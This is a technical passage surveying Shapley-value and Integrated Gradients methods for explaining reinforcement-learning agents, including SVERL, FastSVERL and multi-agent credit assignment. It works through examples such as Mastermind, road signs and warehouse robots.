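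A simplified game of Mastermind illustrates all three explanations. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess gives a reward of −1. In Beechey and colleagues' example, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue has a positive value for behaviour because it leads the agent to guess BA, and for the outcome because it rules out worse guesses. Its value for prediction is negative because two codes remain, which makes the expected return −0.5, whereas a clue of zero correct letters would have left only BB and an expected return of 0.

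Prediction values can still guide an agent's choices in some tasks. In a dice game that rewards high totals, the agent may reroll either or both of two dice. In every state, the prediction value of a die was negative exactly when the best policy was to reroll it. Beechey and colleagues suggest that such values might help an agent decide what to change, but this works in the dice game because the agent can directly replace the feature that lowers the estimate, whereas changing the distance shown on a sign would not improve a vehicle's position.

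### Conditional and marginal treatment of hidden features

The formulas above use a conditional average, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP. The common shortcut of treating hidden features as independent of the known ones gives a marginal average instead. For behaviour it is

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi\big((s_C, S_{\bar C}), a\big)\big],$$

where $\bar C$ is the set of hidden features and $S$ is a random visited state that supplies only their values. The SHAP package used in the earlier studies takes this approach.

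The two treatments can give different results for the road signs. Suppose the vehicle's program follows the arrow and ignores the distance. The marginal average pairs a known distance of 10 miles with a right arrow half the time and a left arrow half the time, so the vehicle turns right with probability 0.5, the same as when neither feature is known. The direction therefore gets all the credit, 0.5 for the turn at the first junction and 5 for the return at the second, and the distance gets none.

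These values describe which inputs the program uses. The conditional values would be misleading here. They give the distance half the credit because it indicates where the arrow points, even though the program never reads it. A developer using them to decide which sensor to remove might keep the distance sensor unnecessarily.

The marginal average has a different weakness. It depends on how the policy responds to a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles, a sign the vehicle never sees. A program that follows arrows responds sensibly, but a neural network trained only on the two real signs could respond in any way. The Shapley values would then partly reflect the network's behaviour in situations that can't occur.

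Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional average for this reason. They add that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so the marginal average would rarely give a feature a value of exactly zero. This second argument is weaker, because a value close to zero would be nearly as informative to a developer. They also say that their framework works with either average. A developer can therefore use the conditional average to learn what information the behaviour reflects, or the marginal average to learn which inputs the network responds to.

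The conditional average is also harder to calculate than the marginal average, which needs only a sample of visited states. With many features, few visited states share the same known values, so the developer has to learn a model of which hidden values are likely.

### Hiding a feature once or for the whole episode

The outcome payoff hides features in only one state. A four-square corridor from Beechey and colleagues illustrates this and shows why a Shapley value can be negative. The agent starts in square 1 or 2 with equal probability. From square 1 it has to go east to square 2, then north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. Each move, including a move into a wall, gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. The agent makes 1/7 of its decisions in square 1 and 2/7 in each of squares 2, 3 and 4, so with all features hidden it goes north with probability 6/7 and east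 with probability 1/7.

In square 2, north is the right move. The east–west coordinate, $x$, rules out square 1 and makes the agent certain. The north–south coordinate, $y$, is the same in squares 1 and 2, so knowing only $y$ makes square 1 more likely than before, and the probability of going north falls to 2/3.

| What the agent knows in square 2 | Probability of going north | Expected return |
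|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 7 |
| $y$ only | 2/3 | 6.5 |
| Both | 1 | 7 |

The Shapley values are 0.33 for $x$ and −0.17 for $y$. Knowing $y$ alone hurts the agent, even though the reading is correct, because the same value of $y$ also fits a square where another move is best. In square 1 both values are positive, 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$. They are much larger there because an agent that sees neither feature keeps running north into the wall. It wastes six moves on average, since the features stay hidden each time it is in square 1.

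In most practical tasks, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the features are missing for only one step. A warehouse robot that loses its battery reading for a tenth of a second will carry on as before, and the reading's outcome value will be close to zero. But if it lost the reading for a whole shift, it might run flat. The outcome value for a single state is therefore a poor measure of whether the robot needs the sensor.

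Beechey and colleagues also defined a global version that hides the features in every state and averages the resulting Shapley values over the states the agent visits. In a grid with the same best moves as the corridor, the global value was 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$. Beechey and colleagues suggest using such values to decide, for example, which parts of a road system to improve for autonomous vehicles. However, like removing an agent from its team, hiding a feature throughout an episode can take the agent into states it rarely or never visited in training.

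### Averages that cancel out

Beechey and colleagues prove that, for behaviour and predictions, a feature's local values always average to zero over all visited states, so this average can't measure the feature's general importance. On the road, each feature contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The prediction values cancel in the same way.

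This happens because the payoffs are themselves averages over visited states. The vehicle turns right in half of its decisions. If the developer calculates the probability of a right turn from the distance alone, it is 1 at the first junction and 0 at the second, which again averages 0.5. The average is the same whichever features are known, so adding a feature can't change it. Marginal values also average to zero if the hidden values come from the same visited states, because hiding one group of features then has the same average effect as hiding all the others, and the terms of the Shapley formula cancel in pairs.

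Outcome values don't have to average to zero, because their baseline is the return of an agent that acts without information in $s$. For each feature, the outcome value is 0 at one junction and 2.5 at the other, an average of 1.25.

For behaviour, a common solution is to average the absolute SHAP values, so that positive and negative contributions both count as importance. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested whether this measure also predicts a feature's effect on the return. They ran ordinary SHAP on agents trained for six tasks: landing a spacecraft and moving five kinds of simulated robot. They then replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured the return over 100 episodes.

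In five of the six tasks, hiding a more important feature tended to lower the return more, with correlations between importance and remaining return from −0.53 to −0.91. In the sixth, a hopping robot, the correlation was −0.04. Hiding any one of its 11 features caused nearly the same collapse in return, however little the feature had influenced the robot's actions. When the researchers retrained the hopper without one feature, it recovered most of its performance in eight of the 11 cases, which suggests that the original policy depended on most features more than the task required.

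Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the reason is instability, since a hopping robot can fall over, unlike a swimming one. SVERL's distinction between behaviour and outcomes fits this explanation. A feature that changes a motor's torque only slightly has a small behaviour value, but its outcome value can be large if the change makes the robot fall. Engelhardt and colleagues left computing Shapley values for the return to future work.

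The test is also weak because it removes one robot at a time. Hiding some features individually did little damage, but hiding several of them together often ruined the agent's performance. These features may have been substitutes for one another, in which case their SHAP importance could be a better guide than the test suggests.

They also warn that SHAP values plotted over time are easy to misread. In the swimming robot, the value of one velocity reading for a motor jumped from strongly positive to strongly negative when the motor reversed direction. The reading was still contributing strongly to the motor's movement, not working against it. Plotting the action above the values helps developers catch such cases.

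### Why one action and not another

Shi and Liu (2025), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference between the best action and an alternative. One version of their payoff is

$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a),$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, $a$ the alternative, and $Q^C$ the expected return under a policy trained only on the features in $C$. Another version averages the difference over all alternatives.

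*Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes a grid of nine squares where moving right is always best. In one corner, the Shapley values for the worth of moving right were 3.2 for the row and 7.8 for the column, while those for moving up were 3.2 and 5.8. The differences, 0 for the row and 2 for the column, fit the fact that moving right changes only the column. In another corner, however, the same comparison gave the row a value of −1.2, because the method compares the squares that the two moves lead to, and the alternative took the agent into a different row.

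The method trains a policy for each subset of features, so its values describe what various agents could achieve with different inputs, not how one particular agent uses them. SVERL's behaviour values can compare two actions because Shapley values are linear, although Shi and colleagues say that SVERL can't make such comparisons. At the first junction, the direction contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right and −0.25 to the probability of turning left, so it contributes 0.5 to the difference between them. The counterfactual method adds a comparison of the actions' returns, which matters when the agent prefers the worse action.

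### Whether the values help people

A common objection to Shapley explanations is that they lack causal meaning. In the road-sign example, the conditional values attribute 2.5 points of the return at the second junction to the distance, but painting over the distance would not affect a vehicle that follows arrows. Beechey and colleagues accept that their values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. They regard the values as precise measures of contribution that can suggest hypotheses, which people must test separately.

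One example uses Minesweeper, where the agent opens squares on a grid and has to avoid hidden mines. In one position, the unopened squares with mines had negative outcome values, possibly because seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. The researchers checked the behaviour values and found that each unopened square did raise the probability of opening that same square. This supports the explanation, but the check uses the same kind of value as the original finding. Changing the agent's input and watching which square it opens would be a more independent test.

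In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's two coordinates, then gave a plausible explanation of why one mattered more than the other. When they corrected the values in 2025, they explained that their earlier reasoning had considered only some coalitions of features, while a Shapley value averages over all of them. If the people who designed the method can find a convincing explanation for swapped values, a developer under time pressure probably can too.

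They also suggest replacing standard Shapley values with a causal version. If a low battery makes a robot slow, for instance, this version would credit the battery reading rather than dividing the credit between battery and speed. But the credit would then reflect causes in the environment. If the robot's policy reads only the speed, the battery would get credit for a decision made without its reading.

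Neither paper tests SVERL's explanations on people, and the 2025 one calls for user studies. Studies of other explanation methods offer some guidance. Heuillet and colleagues' survey describes a method that explains an agent's actions in the strategy game StarCraft II through chains of cause and effect. People who saw these explanations predicted the agent's actions better and rated the explanations more highly, but did not trust the agent significantly more. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) asked 30 participants to predict a StarCraft II agent's next action and then write their own explanation of it. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down, then rated the explanations on qualities such as usefulness and trust.

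The same design would work for Shapley values, except that participants should predict what happens after a change to the agent's observations, because predicting the next action is too easy when an explanation can name it. One group could see conditional values for the road signs, another marginal values and a third no explanation. The researchers could then ask what the vehicle will do if someone covers the distances. A participant who relied on the conditional values might well give a worse answer than one who saw no explanation.

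### What a team adds

For any one agent, its teammates are part of the environment. They affect which states the agent visits and what return follows from its actions. Attributions for behaviour, returns and predictions each depend on at least one of these, so they can change when a teammate learns, even if the agent's own policy stays the same.

Suppose robot A stands in front of two aisles, sees which one robot B is in and takes the other. A delivers one parcel if its aisle is free and none if B is in the way. At first, B uses each aisle half the time. When B is in the left aisle, A always turns right, but it would do so only half the time if it couldn't see B. B's position therefore contributes 0.5 to the probability of turning right and 0.5 parcels to the return. If B then learns to use only the left aisle, A turns right in every visited state. The average over those states is a right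 turn even when B's position is hidden, so both contributions fall to zero.

A's policy still depends on B's position as much as before. If the developer removed A's camera because its value was zero, the problem would appear only when B broke down in the right aisle. The developer can separate a change in A from a change in B by using the same set of states, saved from before B's training, for both calculations. If the values return to their earlier levels with the old states, A's policy has not changed in this respect. The values need frequent updates while all the robots are still learning. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) addresses this problem, among others, with a faster method.

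When two robots observe the same signal, the developer also has to choose whether to treat it as one player or two. If the signal tells both robots where a parcel is waiting, hiding it from A alone may make no difference, because B still fetches the parcel. Hiding it from both means neither robot fetches it. Treating the signal as one player measures its value to the team, while treating it as two measures what each robot gains from seeing it. With a separate player for every robot and feature, three robots with ten features each already form over a billion coalitions.

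SVERL also assumes that the agent sees the full state and acts only on its current features. Agents in a team usually see only part of the state and remember what they saw earlier. If A watched B enter the left aisle a second ago, hiding B's current position removes very little information. To measure the contribution of B's position, the developer would have to hide it from A's whole history or treat earlier observations as additional players. The developer would also have to average the return over the situations that A can't distinguish, since A's observations may be the same whether the aisle is clear or a third robot is just around the corner.

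## Approximating feature attributions with neural networks

SVERL's exact values quickly become impossible to compute as the number of features $n$ grows, because each of the $2^n$ feature subsets needs its own average over visited states. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining specific behaviours of agents, puts the practical limit at about 20 features. Beechey and colleagues outlined a sampling method in 2025 but did not test it. Sampling must also be repeated for each state, and again for every state when the policy changes. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek published in November 2025, instead trains neural networks that give the attributions for any state in a single evaluation.

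### A network for the payoffs

The first network estimates the payoff of any set of visible features. For explanations of behaviour, each training step works as follows:

1. Take a state $s$ that the agent visited, a random action $a$ and a random subset of features $C$.
2. Replace the features outside $C$ with a placeholder value that never occurs in real states.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the error $\big(\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid C)\big)^2$, where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability the agent gives the action when it sees everything and $\hat\pi$ is the network's output.

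The network can't match every target, because states that look the same with the placeholders can have different targets. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs the average of those targets, which is the conditional average SVERL requires. With both features of the road sign hidden, the target for a right turn is 1 at the first junction and 0 at the second, so the best output is 0.5. The agent never receives the placeholder, so its policy doesn't change. For predictions, the target is the agent's estimate of its return.

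### Shapley values by least squares

The second network takes a state and an action and outputs a Shapley value for every feature. The obvious way to train it is with correct answers. Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Payoff Machines*, did this for voting games, where they could compute exact Shapley values for thousands of examples. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train such a network without them, and FastSVERL adopts it. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution to a least-squares problem:

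$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\Big(v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\phi_i\Big)^2\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in N}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

Shapley values are the shares whose sums come closest, on a weighted average, to the payoffs of all the partial coalitions, provided that they add up to the payoff of the full coalition. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) applies the required weights by drawing a size $s$ between 1 and $n-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then drawing a subset of that size uniformly at random. With 36 features, about a quarter of the subsets drawn contain only one feature or all but one.

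With three players, as in the warehouse robot example, all six partial coalitions have equal weight. Without the constraint, the best fit is 6.6 for A, 6.6 for B and −0.4 for C. These add up to 12.8, but the team delivers six parcels. Subtracting a third of the excess from each gives 4.33, 4.33 and −2.67, the exact Shapley values.

FastSVERL makes the same correction to the second network's output $\hat\phi$:

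$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Big).$$

Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the estimates further from the true values, as long as the two payoffs it uses are exact. However, it spreads the error evenly across features, so a feature that contributes nothing can end up with a small nonzero value. In their tests on census data, the average distance from the true values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 with it applied only after training, and 0.023 with it also applied during training. FastSVERL applies it only after training, so it may be losing some accuracy.

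Unlike the error that trains Shapley Q-value, the least-squares error includes the payoffs of partial coalitions, which determine how the credit is divided.

### Why outcomes are the hardest to explain

The outcome payoff hides features in only one state, $s_e$, so each combination of $s_e$ and $C$ defines a different policy with its own return to estimate. A game with 8 features and 53 states has $256 \times 53 = 13{,}568$ such policies. A game with 36 features and $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states has about $2 \times 10^{22}$.

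Beechey and Şimşek cover them all with one value function, $V(s \mid s_e, C)$, which takes the state to be explained and the visible features as extra inputs. It learns from single steps by reducing

$$\big(r + \gamma V(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C)\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. When the agent is in $s_e$, it chooses its action with the probabilities from the first network. Everywhere else it follows its normal policy. What the network learns about one combination can then carry over to similar ones.

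This version needs new experience, collected with the modified policies. A second version learns the value of each action from stored experience. It can reuse every record for every combination of $s_e$ and $C$, because the environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it. The second version learned faster in the tests, but it needs records of the states and actions that an agent with missing information would encounter. Neither version has been proven to converge, whereas perfect training would bring the networks for behaviour and predictions to their correct solutions.

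### Accuracy in small games and convergence in large ones

Most of the tests use Mastermind, the code-breaking game from the previous section. In the smallest version, the code has two letters and the agent gets two guesses, which gives the 8 features and 53 states above. Exact values are available for this version, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour payoffs, the outcome payoffs and the Shapley values for outcomes. The errors were also low in a seven-state grid and, for behaviour and predictions, in a version of Mastermind with 15 features and over 100,000 states.

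A mean squared error of 0.01 can be large when the attributions explain probabilities. Its square root, 0.1, is the typical size of an error. If eight features together raise the probability of an action by 0.8, their average contribution is also 0.1. A developer would want the typical error to be well below 0.1 before ranking the features.

Outcomes are also easy to explain in Mastermind. Every guess adds a row to the board, so a state never recurs within a game and the missing features affect only one decision. The payoff is then the average of the agent's ordinary action values, weighted by the first network's probabilities. The conditioned value function is needed when an agent can return to $s_e$, as it can in the grid.

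The largest versions have four-letter codes, 81 possible guesses and far too many states to compute exact values. The table gives the results for behaviour, averaged over ten runs.

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for payoff network | Updates for Shapley network | Final error of payoff network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $4.3 \times 10^{7}$ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.0038 |
| 30 | $3.5 \times 10^{9}$ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.0036 |
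| 36 | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.0037 |

Training settled at a similar error in every run and took no longer in the larger games. This is good evidence that the method remains practical as games grow, but it doesn't show that the attributions are accurate. The payoff network has clearly learned something. If the agent always commits to one of the 81 guesses, a network that gave every guess the same probability would have an error of 0.0122. But the lowest possible error is unknown, because the hidden features cause some of the error.

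The second network's error is even harder to interpret. When players interact, even a perfect set of Shapley values can leave a large error, although Beechey and Şimşek suggest that an error near zero would mean the network has learned to explain the first network's payoffs. The best fit for the three robots has a mean squared error of 5.6, even though the corrected values are exact. For outcomes, the final error rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36, which could reflect worse attributions, stronger interactions or the larger rewards in the longer games.

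Such values are hard to check by eye, as one position from the largest game shows. The agent has made four guesses and is about to guess CCCB. The second, third and fourth guesses have the most influence, and the first has almost none. But the first guess still matters, because the later three leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue for the first rules out CCBC. Beechey and Şimşek consider its low influence sensible because they think the guess is now redundant. The agent may have been going to guess CCCB anyway, or the approximation may be wrong, and there are no exact values to compare it with. An easy test would be to add a random number that the policy ignores to the agent's observations and see whether its attribution stays near zero.

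### Doing without the first network

The second network learns from the first one's payoffs, so it inherits their errors, and training it for longer can't correct them. In the small games, Shapley networks trained on estimated payoffs were less accurate than those trained on exact ones. Outcomes have the longest chain of estimates, because the behaviour payoffs are used to estimate the outcome payoffs, which are then used to estimate the Shapley values.

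Beechey and Şimşek found that they could leave out the payoff network for behaviour and predictions. The second network's target then uses a single visited state $s'$ with the same visible features as $s$, instead of $v(C)$. For the robot that turns left in three quarters of its visits with a given battery reading, each target is 1 or 0, and least squares recovers the average, 0.75. In the smallest Mastermind game, leaving out the payoff network halved the total training time for behaviour, and the attributions were as accurate as with exact payoffs. It saved little time for outcomes, where most of the computation goes into the value function.

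The shortcut depends on finding other states that match. If a robot's readings have many decimal places, no two recorded states may have any reading in common. The only match for $s$ is then $s$ itself, so every non-empty subset of features appears to reveal the whole state, and all features get the same Shapley value. The paper mentions learning a model of the likely hidden values, but that would again require training a second network, which would add a second source of error.

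*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses screen images from Atari video games to 16 features and runs SHAP on each state. This makes the calculation manageable, but the features come from a neural network, so a developer still has to find out what each one represents.

### Old experience and changing policies

The averages in FastSVERL should run over the states that the current policy visits. If collecting new data is too expensive, a developer may have only the agent's training history, which includes the habits of earlier policies. Beechey and Şimşek give each record the weight

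$$w_t = \frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)},$$

the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If the agent used to turn left with probability 0.2 and now does so with probability 0.8, a recorded left turn counts four times and any other move a quarter.

In the smallest Mastermind game, this importance weighting reduced the error, but less than fresh data did. In the grid, the raw weights did worse than no weights, and weighting helped only after the researchers divided the weights in each batch by their sum.

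This formula warrants caution because the proper weight for a state is how often the current policy visits it compared with the old ones, and the ratio of action probabilities is a poor substitute. In the example, the old policy turns left with probability 0.2, which gets a weight of 4, and makes other moves with probability 0.8, which get a weight of 0.25. The average weight is therefore $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 1$. The same holds in any state where the old policy could take every action, so on average the raw weights add noise without shifting the emphasis from the old states to the new ones. It is less clear why the normalised weights helped.

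The same problem arises continuously while a policy is still learning. In another Mastermind experiment, Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent alongside the networks explaining its predictions, and varied how many updates those networks received per policy update. With 1 or 2 updates, the explanation error jumped when the agent's return rose sharply, because the attributions still described the earlier policy. With 10 or 50, the error stayed relatively low throughout. The ratio made little difference when explaining behaviour in the grid.

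So the attributions are least reliable when the agent is changing fastest, which may be when a developer most wants them. Keeping the explanation networks current takes most of the training updates. In a team, these networks also need updating when a teammate learns.

### Agents as the players

The same scheme could in principle estimate agents' contributions. The first network would predict the team's return from a state and a list of the agents present, and the second would give each agent's local Shapley value. Ordinary experience is enough to average out hidden features, but, as with Shapley Q-value, it doesn't include the returns of partial teams, so the developer would still need rollouts with agents missing.

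Agents are easier to handle than features in one respect: an absent agent stays absent for the rest of the episode, so each coalition needs only one modified team instead of one per state. The first network might not be needed either, because the return of a single rollout from state $s$ with coalition $C$ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of $v(s,C)$. The rollouts should start from states that the full team reaches, since those are the states to be explained.

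Several recent papers contain parts of this scheme. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) runs 2,000 episodes for every coalition of up to three agents, with the others frozen, and trains a small network to predict the total reward from what the coalition first observes. The paper calculates the agents' synergies directly from these payoffs. A team of ten has 175 such coalitions, which would take 350,000 episodes. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes predicting a language-model agent's Shapley value before a task starts, from the task and the agent's track record, to decide whether to use that agent. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* trains credits to satisfy the Shapley axioms without using coalition payoffs.

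The largest demonstration, *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), divides responsibility for carbon emissions among as many as 1,951 power plants and consumers in electricity grids. A neural network predicts the emissions of any coalition, and least squares turns the predictions into shares, tens of thousands of times faster than other sampling methods. The network's training data contained no noise because a standard optimisation gives the exact emissions of any coalition, an advantage that a robot team lacks.

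None of these papers trains both of FastSVERL's networks with agents as the players. Ruggeri and colleagues' deterministic predator game would suit a first test, because computing its exact Shapley values takes few rollouts. Researchers could train the networks on some hunts and test them on others, using an equal split among the predators as the baseline.

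## Integrated Gradients and other continuous attributions

Integrated Gradients needs neither coalitions nor the extra networks that FastSVERL trains to avoid evaluating thousands of them. It gradually moves all of a model's inputs from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how strongly each one affects the output along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for networks that process images, text and molecules. A developer can apply it to a policy network as soon as the policy exists, and again whenever the policy changes.

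### From one gradient to an average

The gradient of a network's output with respect to an input feature measures how much the output changes per small change in that feature. It can be zero even for a feature that matters. Suppose a robot brakes with probability $\min(x, 1)$, where $x$ measures how close the nearest obstacle is. At $x = 2$ the robot always brakes, and would still do so if the obstacle were slightly closer, so the gradient is zero. But the robot would not brake at all if $x$ were 0, so its braking is entirely due to the obstacle. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to argue against relying on a single gradient.

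Their solution is to average the gradient over the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the braking robot with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives the obstacle an attribution of 1.

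A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image for an image classifier.
2. Divide the line from the baseline to the input into $m$ equal steps and compute the gradient at the end of each step.
3. Average the $m$ gradients for each feature and multiply the result by the feature's change from the baseline.
4. Check that the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and increase $m$ if they don't.

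Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the exact integral, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000.

They found no experiment that could separate a poor attribution method from a model that behaves oddly, so they justified the method with axioms. Four of these are the Shapley axioms, applied to features. Completeness corresponds to efficiency: the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Dummy corresponds to nullity, linearity is unchanged, and symmetry applies to features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. The other two are new:

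- Sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Completeness guarantees this, since no other feature can account for the change.
- Implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers differ.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP also satisfies implementation invariance. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, violate it because their rules for passing credit backwards through the layers depend on how the network is built.

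Any smooth path from the baseline to the input guarantees all of these axioms except symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. If a path raises one of two interchangeable features ahead of the other, it gives them unequal credit for some symmetric function. The proof does not rule out averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value.

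### A rule for sharing costs

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind Integrated Gradients in 1974, for games in which every player is negligibly small. Economists use it to divide the cost of a project among customers with different demands. In Integrated Gradients, features replace the customers' demands, the model's output replaces the cost, and the baseline replaces zero demand.

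Suppose two warehouses draw 1 and 3 units of power from a shared line, and the cost in euros is the cube of the total, here 64. The Aumann-Shapley rule raises both demands proportionally from zero. At a fraction $t$ of full demand, the total is $4t$ and the marginal cost is $3(4t)^2 = 48t^2$ euros per unit. This averages €16 per unit over the whole path, so the warehouses pay €16 and €48.

Under the ordinary Shapley value, each warehouse buys either its full demand or nothing. The small warehouse adds €1 to the cost if it comes first and €37 if it comes second, so it pays the average, €19, and the large one pays €45. If the large warehouse then splits its account into three accounts of one unit each, there are four equal customers, who pay €16 each. The small warehouse's bill falls by €3 although neither warehouse has changed how much power it uses. The Aumann-Shapley price is €16 per unit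 both before and after the split.

### Where the two methods disagree

A small function shows the difference for features. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. On the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so

$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because either one alone leaves the output at 0 and whichever is added second raises it to 1. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives both results for arbitrary baselines and inputs.

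The Shapley calculation uses only the four corners of the square, where each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so $x_1 x_2^2$ equals $x_1 x_2$ at the corners. Integrated Gradients uses the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, where the output is twice as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$.

How a designer encodes a feature can therefore change the result. Suppose $x_1$ is a robot's mass and $x_2$ its speed. If the network received the squared speed instead, the same output would be a product of two features, and Integrated Gradients would also give each of them 1/2. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), stretching or shifting a feature, as a change of units does, leaves the attributions unchanged as long as the model compensates for it. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020)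 point out in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* that Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline also stay the same when a feature is squared.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on a bottleneck function, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. If $x_1$ is the hourly capacity of a robot that packs parcels and $x_2$ that of a robot that carries them, the packing robot limits deliveries at every point on the straight path from the baseline to the input. A manager deciding which robot to upgrade would find the credits of 1 and 0 more useful. But removing the carrying robot would stop all deliveries, even though its credit is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between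 the methods as somewhat subjective.

Ward and colleagues describe both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients as path integrals. A Shapley value with a fixed baseline averages over $n!$ paths, one for each order of the features, and each path changes one feature at a time from its baseline value to its actual value. With two features, the two paths run along the sides of the square, while Integrated Gradients takes the diagonal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, lists the path as one of five choices that define an attribution method, along with the payoff function, the baseline, the distribution of any random changes to the input, and the rule by which some methods pass credit through a network's layers. In the examples above, both methods use the same model and baseline, so their results differ only because of the path.

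### Robots that are present with some probability

Ward and colleagues remark that it makes no sense to add half a player to a sports team. The multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972, gives half a player a meaning: the player is present half the time. Each agent $i$ is present with probability $t_i$, independently of the others, and the extension is the expected payoff:

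$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} t_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - t_i).$$

In the three-robot warehouse, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that A, B and C are present. At least one of A and B is there with probability $a + b - ab$. They then deliver ten parcels without C and six with it, or $10 - 4c$ on average. The expected number of deliveries is therefore

$$F(a,b,c) = (a + b - ab)(10 - 4c).$$

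Now apply Integrated Gradients, with the empty warehouse $(0,0,0)$ as the baseline and the full team $(1,1,1)$ as the input. On the straight line $a = b = c = t$, the partial derivatives for A and C are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = (1-t)(10-4t), \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial c} = -4(2t - t^2).$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 4.33 for A and −2.67 for C. B also gets 4.33 because its derivative is the same as A's on this line. These are the Shapley values. A's derivative is also the average contribution $m_A(q)$ from the earlier method that tosses a biased coin for each teammate, so that method was already an Integrated Gradients calculation.

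The two results agree for every team. On the diagonal, agent $i$'s derivative is its average marginal contribution when each teammate is present with probability $t$. A particular coalition of $s$ teammates occurs with probability $t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}$, and

$$\int_0^1 t^s (1-t)^{n-s-1}\, dt = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!},$$

which is the Shapley weight $w(s)$. Feng and colleagues use this integral to prove that the two methods agree on any product of distinct features, and therefore on sums of such products. The robots' $F$ is a sum of this kind.

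The extension also connects several other scores, which turn out to be gradients at single points on the diagonal:

| Where on the diagonal | A | B | C | What the gradient measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, $t = 0$ | 10 | 10 | 0 | What each robot delivers alone |
| Middle, $t = 1/2$ | 4 | 4 | −3 | The Banzhaf value |
| End, $t = 1$ | 0 | 0 | −4 | The effect of removing one robot from the full team |
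| Average over the line | 4.33 | 4.33 | −2.67 | The Shapley value |

Removing one robot at a time misses A and B, and a single gradient misses the obstacle in front of the braking robot, because in both cases the output has levelled off where the developer measures it.

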